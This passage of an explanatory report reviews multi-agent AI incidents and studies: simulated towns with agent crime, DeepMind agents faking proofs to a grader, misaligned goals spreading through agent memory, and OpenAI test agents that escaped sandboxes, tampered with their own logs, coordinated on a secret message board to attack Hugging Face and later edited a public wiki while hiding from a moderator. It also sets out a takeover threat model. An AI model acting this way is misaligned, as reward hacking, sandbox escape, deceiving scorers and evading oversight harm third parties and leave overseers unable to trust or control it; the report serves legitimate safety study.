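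The better count of failures is therefore ten, though the agent was hardly responsible for one of them. The company that hosts Kimi K2.5 cut off Quinn's answers on topics that are politically sensitive in China, and Quinn's owner saw only an "unknown error".

Some accounts credit the study with findings it does not contain. Sharma (2026) reposted a viral message from X that cites *Agents of Chaos* and warns about agents in finance and commerce "once they start competing". No experiment in the study tested collusion, gave the agents rival goals or rewarded one for beating another. The closest thing to a conflict was when Ash tried to shut down Flux, following instructions that a researcher had planted. Readers on X had also added a correction saying the paper was not an official Stanford or Harvard publication.

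### Five simulated towns

Emergence World comes closer to what that message described. In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at Emergence AI, a New York startup that builds agents, ran five copies of the same simulated town for 15 days of real time. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), each town had ten agents, with roles such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator. In four towns a single model ran all the agents, and the fifth used a mixture of models.

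The agents had more than 120 tools, many of which worked only in certain places. For example, an agent had to go to the town hall to vote. Proposals could create an agent, delete one or redistribute credits, and took effect if they won 70% of the vote. Energy and resources ran down over time, so agents had to keep replenishing them. Real news and New York weather also reached the towns.

The results differed greatly. The crime figures come from Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* and AgentUpdate.

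| Model in the town | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 crimes in 15 days, including coordinated arson |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 crimes, then collapse after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | No crime wave, but only two proposals, and most agents died because they neglected the tasks that kept them alive |
| Mixture | Claude agents used coercion, which they had not done in their own town |

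Agents in the Grok town committed about 46 crimes a day, almost exactly the same rate as the Gemini agents, though the Grok town has the worst reputation. The crime rate alone therefore can't explain why the Grok town collapsed and the Gemini town didn't.

The designers had made crime easy. Desmarais writes in *AI agents engage in theft, intimidation, and societal collapse* that the towns had rules against theft and intimidation, yet the agents' tools included "punch" and "intimidate". aigovernancelead adds in *Emergence World* that they could commit arson. An agent looking through a list of tools for something to do may try one simply because it is there. The number of crimes therefore depends partly on the design of the town, though this doesn't make the behaviour acceptable, particularly as the Claude agents had the same tools for crime and didn't use them.

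A comparison between companies would also be unfair. Each model had only one town, and nobody knows how much the outcome would vary if the same town were run again. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were their makers' cheaper, faster models, while Claude Sonnet was a mid-range one.

In *The World that deleted itself*, reamby objects that using the word "collapse" assumes everyone agrees on what a working society looks like. The deaths in the GPT-5-mini town, for instance, look less like social breakdown than like weak agents forgetting to do routine jobs, which is a familiar problem.

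The most important claim comes from the mixed town, where Akkil and colleagues found that agents with the same model behaved differently depending on which other agents were there. They conclude that safety tests should cover the whole system, including the other agents, not just the model. One mixed town is weak evidence for this, but the conclusion is plausible because a language model's behaviour depends heavily on the text it has just read, and in a group much of that text comes from other agents.

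### Was the problem a lack of enforcement?

The towns may have failed because they had rules but nothing enforced them. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) makes a version of this argument. Many agent programs ask a model to review a plan before carrying it out. Wang examined five common ones and found that they record the reviewer's warning but carry out the plan anyway.

Wang separates two probabilities. The first, p_d, is the chance that the reviewer flags a malicious step, and the second, p_e, is the chance that the program stops when it does. The program blocks an attack only if both happen, so Wang gives this lower limit for the share of attacks that succeed:

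attack success ≥ 1 − p_d × p_e

If nobody acts on a reviewer's warnings (p_e is zero), a better reviewer makes no difference. To test this, Wang inserted malicious steps into agents' plans and compared two versions of each program, with the same reviewer in both. The attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time when the program only recorded warnings, and 10.8% of the time when any warning stopped it. In a test of five commercial models on 50 tasks, stopping on any warning cut the attacks' success rate to 2% or less and wrongly stopped at most 2% of harmless tasks.

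The practical advice is good, but the formula overestimates how often attacks succeed. With p_e at zero, it predicts that every attack will succeed, but about half failed. When warnings do stop the program, it predicts a success rate of at least about 29%, well above the measured 10.8%. This is probably because the formula counts every attack that the program does not block as a success, while some attacks fail for other reasons.

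The test also gave the attacker an unusual advantage by letting it edit the agent's plan directly. When Wang instead put malicious instructions in tool results, as an ordinary prompt injection would, only 1.8% succeeded, even without enforcement. Ash's holidays show that a patient attacker can do much better.

The enforcement gap is a weak explanation of Emergence World. Wang's experiments involve single agents under attack, whereas the towns had no outside attacker, and Wang uses the towns only as a "motivating analogy". Wang also attributes a different problem to each of three towns: missing enforcement to Grok's, a failure to detect problems to GPT's, and too much conformity to Claude's. This scheme leaves out the Gemini town, which had the most crimes.

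Enforcement was the same in all five towns. The simulation blocked an agent from voting outside the town hall, whatever the agent wrote, but did not block theft or arson. Crime was therefore possible in every town, so enforcement can't explain why the Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and the Claude agents none. Blocking theft would have prevented the thefts but would not have kept the GPT-5-mini agents alive.

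### Cheating among DeepMind's mathematics agents

An experiment by Google DeepMind fits the enforcement explanation much better. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems, from simple exercises to open conjectures. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their instructions banned cheating. They could post on a bulletin board, message each other and read a shared library that included every proof the automatic grader accepted.

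In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 problems correctly. Then one agent found that it could get the grader to accept a worthless proof by redefining some mathematical notation. The fake proof went into the library, where other agents could copy the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Of the 100 agents, 62 never noticed the exploit. Nine used it readily, and five more gave in after hesitating. Some of these concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff, since fake proofs kept passing. Others found that each problem disappeared from the list once someone had submitted an accepted proof, so honest work was wasted. The other 24 agents objected by posting public warnings, filing bug reports and proposing ways to repair the grader. One of them announced that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity.

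Although 24 agents objected and only 14 cheated, the objectors had no effect. They could not remove a fake proof, challenge it or penalise anyone, and no person was reading their reports as they came in. This is a problem for Yann LeCun's idea that good AI systems will take down bad ones, because the good systems also need the authority to do so. Giving them that authority creates another danger: the agent Ash threw researchers off the server because of a forged list.

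The experiment also shows why testing one agent is not enough. All 100 agents ran the same model with the same instructions, yet some cheated and others protested. A tester who examined only one would have been more likely to see it protest than cheat, and might have concluded that the model was honest.

### Goals that pass through an agent's memory

Bad behaviour spread among the mathematics agents because they shared a library. It can also spread from one agent to a later one through saved notes. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They cite a real example of such a channel from a hacking test in July, in which OpenAI's agents left notes for one another.

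Each test has two sessions. The agent in the first has instructions that make it misaligned but lacks the tool or permission it needs to act. The agent in the second has normal instructions, an unrelated job and the missing tool or permission, and receives only the first agent's memory. In one scenario, the first agent's instructions lead it to treat a folder of team documents as dangerous, but it cannot delete anything, so it leaves a note. The second agent, whose job is to save some changes to a project, reads the note, finds the folder and deletes the team's only copy of its operating guides.

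Das and colleagues built 20 such scenarios and tested 11 models on them. When the first agent's instructions stated the bad goal outright, the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs, ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the instructions described only what the first agent valued, without stating a goal or telling it to leave notes, the rate was 18%. Without misaligned instructions, the second agent never did the harmful thing.

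These rates do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers used an automated search to find instructions that would produce the behaviour. Some of the explicit instructions told the agent to record its trick for later sessions. The second agent's behaviour is more informative. It did something harmful because it trusted a note, even though nobody had tampered with its instructions.

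The two obvious defences helped, but not enough. The researchers compared them on the same 156 combinations of model and scenario, where the bad goal got through in 71% of runs with no defence:

- **Checking each note before saving it** cut this to 34%. The checker, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, caught most notes that described obvious harm. It was worse at catching notes that read like ordinary office policy, such as advice to soften a user's emails before sending them. A note like that is only wrong if the user has asked for the exact words, and the checker saw nothing but the note.
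- **Removing the memory tool** cut it to 11%. The first agent wrote its goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, under names such as "STANDING_PRACTICE.md". What usually stopped the goal from spreading was that the second agent never opened the file.

Running unrelated sessions between the first agent and the second did not reliably prevent the harmful action either. The researchers tried this in ten further tests, with up to 100 sessions in each. In eight of them the memory filled up with other notes, and five of those eight still ended in the harmful action almost every time. The effect faded in the other three, which involved the most harmful goals. In one of these, an intermediate agent recognised the instruction as malicious and added a warning.

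A company that upgrades its agents but keeps their memories could also keep the old model's problems. GPT-5.6 Sol copied itself to an outside machine in one of eight runs when it inherited its own note, but in five of eight when it inherited a note from the much weaker GPT-5 Mini.

Encouragingly, the second agents were not very cunning. They tried the forbidden action in 32% of runs even when conditions made it pointless or likely to fail, so a monitor that watched their actions as well as their notes would have had many chances to catch them.

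The first step does not always need misaligned instructions either. Das and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that an early version of Claude Opus 4 left hidden notes for future copies of itself. They also cite reports from OpenAI that its models wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of their own work, including instructions to conceal mistakes.

### From six agents to millions

Agents of Chaos studied six agents for 14 days, or 84 agent-days. If about 2.5 million people use Muse each day, their agents accumulate 84 agent-days roughly every three seconds. Even if none of the six agents had failed, the researchers could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3.5% per agent per day. Among 2.5 million agents, that rate would mean almost 88,000 failures a day, so a trial this small could not show that a mass release is safe.

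The failures that did occur can't give a failure rate either, because the researchers were trying to cause them and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. This matters less for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can also keep trying. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one thought of opening a new channel. Anyone who knows such a method can use it on every agent with the same weakness, so one success in a laboratory is a good reason to fix the weakness before release. For accidents, where nobody is searching for a weakness, one example is little evidence of how often to expect another.

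Small experiments with groups of agents can overstate or understate the risks. Emergence World probably exaggerates some dangers, since few companies will give their agents an arson tool and make them compete to survive. But small groups can also miss problems that larger ones would have. Suppose each mathematics agent had a 1% chance of independently finding the flaw in the grader. A group of ten would have missed it about 90% of the time, and a group of 100 only 37% of the time. After one agent found the flaw, others learned of it through the shared library.

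How far this applies to personal agents depends on how closely they are connected. Muse agents run on separate machines and share no library, so an exploit would spread less easily among them than it did at DeepMind. Agents that read the same websites or meet on Moltbook, a social network for agents, have more ways to pass exploits on.

Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes growing support for testing groups of agents over long periods in realistic surroundings. These tests might not need to be very long, because Akkil and colleagues saw their five towns diverging within the first week. If repeated runs confirm this, a company could learn a good deal by running a few hundred agents together for a week, with their normal safeguards on, before releasing millions.

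## The 1,200 OpenAI agents that organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with one another, although each was supposed to work alone. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told the agents to communicate or carry out the attack.

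Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts published on August 26. OpenAI summarised its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Both accounts draw on the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The chain of thought is the best evidence of why an agent did something, though the reasons a model writes may not be what caused it to act.

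### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a published test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox with no intended internet access.

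About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and OpenAI had trained it to be very persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking filters turned off.

Some of the tasks had no solution, because a program can have a real flaw that gives no way of reaching the flag. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the tasks are unsolvable. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so they were about 47 times as likely to come up there as the other tasks.

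### The message board

Agents that were stuck looked for anything else they could use. One of the few things they could reach was an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages, which they all shared. Late on July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

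OpenAI's agents had done this before. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. By the end of June, agents had gained administrator access to the software service, and on July 4 their activity crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the first board. The agents that OpenAI launched on July 7 created another in about a day.

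Within hours, agents on the new board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify them for using the wrong method. The agents spent the next few days trying to fool this scorer, which OpenAI had not included in its version.

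### The attack

Hundreds of agents looked for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. Some tried to tamper with records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and all of these entries were small, fairly obvious tests. Other agents got past their isolation, reached the internet and searched for information about the scorer.

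On July 10 one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained private files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on the company's machines. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one part of a server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

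At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect some outside process shut them down, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the attack did no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or customers, but that a less secure target could have fared worse.

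### Nine days to find the culprit

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring initially detected it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face then had to rely on Chinese models in its defence, because restrictions on hacking-related work made the leading American ones unusable.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of its own research machines. While investigating on July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed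 its involvement on July 21.

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the first message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to agents that were running ExploitGym and using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the crash in July, responders found that someone had taken over the service, but OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

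The June alert is the hardest to excuse, because staff had already found the board and knew who was using it. OpenAI was monitoring chains of thought in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitor would have raised an alarm in them more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI.

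### Why the agents did it

OpenAI names four patterns of misaligned behaviour behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Reward hacking begins in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader scores a copied answer as highly as one the model worked out itself, training makes copying more likely too.

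OpenAI found cases of this when it reviewed the research model's training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. The agent had briefly asked itself whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." Another agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, but its tools could not set one. It took control of the machine it was using, changed the time and was rewarded.

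Simple arithmetic shows why impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for an accepted answer and 0 for anything else. Honest work succeeds with probability *s*, and cheating gets past the grader with probability *c*. On average, cheating earns more whenever

*c* > *s*

If honest work succeeds 60% of the time, only a very reliable cheat will beat it. On an impossible task, honest work never succeeds, so even a cheat that works once in a thousand attempts earns more. Admitting defeat also earns nothing. Developers can subtract points for cheating, but this helps only if the grader catches enough of it. They can also give points for correctly reporting that a task is broken, as OpenAI now does.

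OpenAI did not intend to set impossible tasks in training, but in runs of this size some tools will fail and some files will be missing. The company found that agents probed their surroundings more as training went on, particularly when the tools they were meant to use did not work.

Other models cheat too. Fortune (2026) reported that METR could not confidently measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in a study of hacking tests that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time.

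OpenAI trains for persistence because difficult problems require it. As a result, agents in ExploitGym rarely gave up, and they tried riskier methods as time went on. Agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Some of the test agents could do far more than any of OpenAI's products allow.

OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training. It teaches its models to share work with other agents through an official tool, and some then tried to make contact when the tool was switched off. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply, so tracking only the total would have missed the change.

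The board then exposed agents to each other's goals. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Das and colleagues found the same weakness when agents acted on notes left in their memory, but here the sender was still running and could apply pressure.

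These patterns reinforced one another. An agent with an impossible task kept going long enough to discover the board, where it found larger projects to work on. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting credentials because these might be useful to the group.

### Division of labour

The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator of the projects to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. The newcomer played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents coordinated.

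Agents also developed rules. They posted "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan. One agent set up a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time it spread. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

The agents did not always coordinate well. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and carried on when nobody did. Other agents ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work.

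### Sacrifices

Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the group. In an early case, an agent volunteered for an experiment that could crash its own run and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes the others voiced growing concern, and eventually warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Another agent promised to run a similar experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it seems to have run the experiment anyway.

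Wijk and colleagues see a good deal of altruism in this. But the volunteers often had little to lose, because they tended to have little budget left or to believe that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk of failing too high.

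Self-interest can't explain all of the agents' cooperation. Agents regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing. Training in collaboration may be enough to explain this, but the investigators did not study the question.

### Why they joined, and which ones refused

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack took part in it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

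| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or infrastructure for shared use | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned them or work was being divided up | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully, but it helps with a disagreement between the two accounts. OpenAI says the attack was an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The second view fits better, since the agents could already produce the flags and the scorer was the main motive for around 60 of the 100. Most, however, were interested in both the scorer and the solutions.

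The agents recognised that the attack was not part of the test. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused. OpenAI describes some that "walked away", including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and said, "We won't." Some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to reboot or delete any of Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

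Agents sometimes dropped a plan when another agent objected. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset through a system the agents had hacked, and asked the board for consent. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, even though it had been willing to break into a company's servers. The first agent obeyed.

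No agent alerted a human, and the investigators' search found only three to six that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that it had no user to tell. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. DeepMind's mathematics agents objected much more often, but no person read their complaints in time either. A clear way to contact a human might have helped, but OpenAI could not have relied on it because so few agents considered contacting one.

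### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, how training had produced the behaviour or the takeover of OpenAI's own machines, which continued after July 13.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the report paraphrases many other passages. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

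The amount of material was a bigger problem. Reading the 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, and there were also about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators did not catch them lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed if they had.

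The investigators could easily get lost. Until their third visit, for example, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was usually the name of the main coordinator.

The basic facts are fairly secure, because the messages survive and OpenAI's separate account matches them on the main events. Claims about motives are weaker. The investigators warn that the AI summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and may have been too charitable about their deception. The most dramatic stories of loyalty and sacrifice therefore deserve some caution.

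Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much the wording encouraged the agents to keep going at all costs.

### How close this came to a rogue deployment

In a post that Platformer quotes, Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The takeover she has in mind starts with a rogue deployment inside an AI company, where agents run without their operator's knowledge or permission and outside its monitoring.

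Cotra expects agents to be capable of establishing a rogue deployment within about six months of her post, or by the end of February 2027. Her six-month estimate covers only this first step. The agents could then recruit newer and more capable models, and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could come to control how it builds future AI. If governments and armed forces also depended on that AI, the agents might eventually be able to seize power.

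OpenAI itself launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and they stopped when their runs ended, so they were not quite a rogue deployment. Events inside OpenAI over the following week came closer to one, because the agents' access to its research cluster gave them control over machines that OpenAI was not watching closely. During the cleanup, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six running workloads that models had created.

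Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the public evidence does not rule out a lasting rogue deployment, or even agents copying their own model out of OpenAI, but he doubts that either happened. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, he also calls the takeover of OpenAI's machines more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face, though the independent investigators did not cover the takeover (Patel, 2026).

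Part of that takeover supports Cotra's account. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. They could do this whether or not the earlier agents were still running. A rogue deployment might likewise last through a series of short-lived agents, each leaving behind something the next can use.

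Other evidence counts against her view. The agents aimed their deception almost entirely at the imagined scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. Many agents accepted the end of their runs, and the attack faded once its coordinators had stopped. Staying hidden for months during an active search would also be much harder than going unnoticed for a week when no one was actively looking.

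There is also no agreed scale for measuring "50% of the way". Her figure is best read as a judgement about how quickly agents' behaviour is getting worse, not as a probability. The evidence for that narrower claim is strong, since the reward hacks she compares the attack with were far smaller.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and hides important issues. He still treats the attack as a serious incident.

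In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) criticises Patel for writing about "civilizations", comrades and conspiracies. She argues that reward hacking and extreme persistence can explain the agents' behaviour without assuming that they felt loyalty or feared death. She says such language makes it easy to forget that OpenAI failed to use proper safeguards and missed warning signs. Patel replies that the behaviour is hard to understand without words like "intention" and "collaboration".

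Olson is right that the agents' excited language is poor evidence of feelings. But explaining their behaviour as determined task completion is not very reassuring, because it implies that a capable agent with an impossible task, plenty of time and weak supervision may attack an unrelated company. That explanation also has to account for the agents that drifted from their own tasks to serve the group.

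Platformer's Casey Newton argues that OpenAI can be responsible for what its models do and also lack full control over them. Losing control of a system is a failure by the people who were running it. Newton was responding to people who dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt, or as the product of a system with no intentions.

What to do next depends on which explanation is right. If impossible tasks were the main cause, better tests and an honest way to give up should prevent most such incidents. The concentration of activity on 198 tasks supports this explanation. If agents now tend to form groups whenever they can, the same thing could happen with ordinary tasks. The research model's training record gives this second explanation some support, because its agents were already finding each other in May, without a hacking test. But those agents, too, were often looking for something they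 needed to finish a blocked task.

People also disagree about how new the incident was. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a turning point. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new. AI agents had cheated and escaped from sandboxes before, but hundreds of them had not worked together against a real company that had no part in the test.

### What follows for agents in public use

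OpenAI stresses that its products run under different conditions. The test agents had no hacking filters, no standing instructions to stay within bounds like those given to its commercial agents, and no second model to review risky actions. In OpenAI's later tests, restoring ChatGPT's usual instructions and software cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a Dot or a Muse agent would do something similar.

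GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, ran only a small share of the agents, but some of those agents broke into a Hugging Face server and copied private data to a public dataset. The model's training had not been enough to keep it within limits, so its customers depended on safeguards added around it.

Personal agents also often face impossible tasks, such as booking a seat on a full flight or getting a refund that a shop will never give. They usually have much less time to spend than the test agents did, and they can tell their users that they failed. These differences make a dangerous escalation much less likely, but they could shrink as companies sell agents that work for longer with fewer interruptions.

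Personal agents already have access to websites and email, so if many of them found a shared place to leave messages, they could influence each other without breaking into anything.

More than 90% of the agents on the board made the same bad decision to join, most of them within hours. This kind of correlated failure would be very dangerous among 10 million personal agents. The agents on the board were nearly all copies of one model, facing similar tasks and reading the same messages. Testing that model one agent at a time would probably have revealed the cheating but not the organised attack.

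The research model that did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face had not been released to customers. As an expert told CBS News for *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, what happens inside leading AI companies now affects everyone outside them. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered this one.

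## OpenAI agents on a public German wiki, and the delay in disclosing it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so the attack did not show whether agents doing ordinary work would organise too. On September 4, 2026, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published evidence that some already had. They had found about 18,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, an old German website for programmers. The agents' job was apparently to look things up on the web within a time limit. OpenAI had not told the public about the episode, although some of its staff had probably known since June.

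### Six weeks on DseWiki

Hardly anyone still used DseWiki, a wiki (a website whose pages visitors can edit) that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

OpenAI meant its agents to read the web but not to write on it. The agents found that they could still edit some old wikis. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates their first test edits, on a site similar to DseWiki, to May 11 and their first posts on DseWiki itself to May 24. A human moderator noticed on June 2 and cleaned up. From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, an average of more than one a minute.

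The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. On June 19 the agents noticed this and began making backup copies whose names started with "ZZZ". One was called "ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive", which suggests how mundane the questions were. The posts stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst on another topic in early July.

Because the lookups were timed, agents left answers for others that might get the same question. They also exchanged advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions, hiding their activity and posing as the site's moderators. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting research fellow at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter (*Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*) that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputes.

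The agents posted under about 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They chose these names themselves, so the number of agents could be higher or lower than 3,700.

### Tracing the posts to OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, the four researchers looked for other signs of unauthorised agents online. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of software might let an agent write when it was only supposed to read, and its answers included early wikis. On DseWiki they found posts that appeared at superhuman speed and dealt with the kind of questions AI companies use in tests.

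Three clues pointed to OpenAI. About half the names the agents used, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to the company, but anyone can pick such a name. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses, but so do many other companies. The best clue was visits to the wiki from OpenAI's own network on June 21 and 22, just before the posts stopped. OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that the agents were its.

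The researchers still had only the posts as evidence, because OpenAI holds the agents' chains of thought. Their account of the task is therefore an educated guess. A timed lookup fits the questions about wages and other statistics much better than a hacking test, which is what Ars Technica thought the task probably was.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents settled on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents for using it, so that later agents already had information about where to look. If so, deleting the pages would not remove that information from the model's parameters. Alternatively, copies of one model may tend to arrive at the same solution to the same obstacle. Kimi K3's suggestion of early wikis gives this second explanation some support, though it doesn't explain the choice of DseWiki in particular.

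### What an ordinary task adds

Some people had explained the July attack on Hugging Face by saying that OpenAI told its agents to hack as part of a test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) that the wiki incident disproves this explanation, because the wiki agents had a harmless task and still broke their limits and hid from a moderator. His argument seems partly right, but the wiki agents never did anything as serious as the July attack, so the hacking test may still explain why the July agents went so much further.

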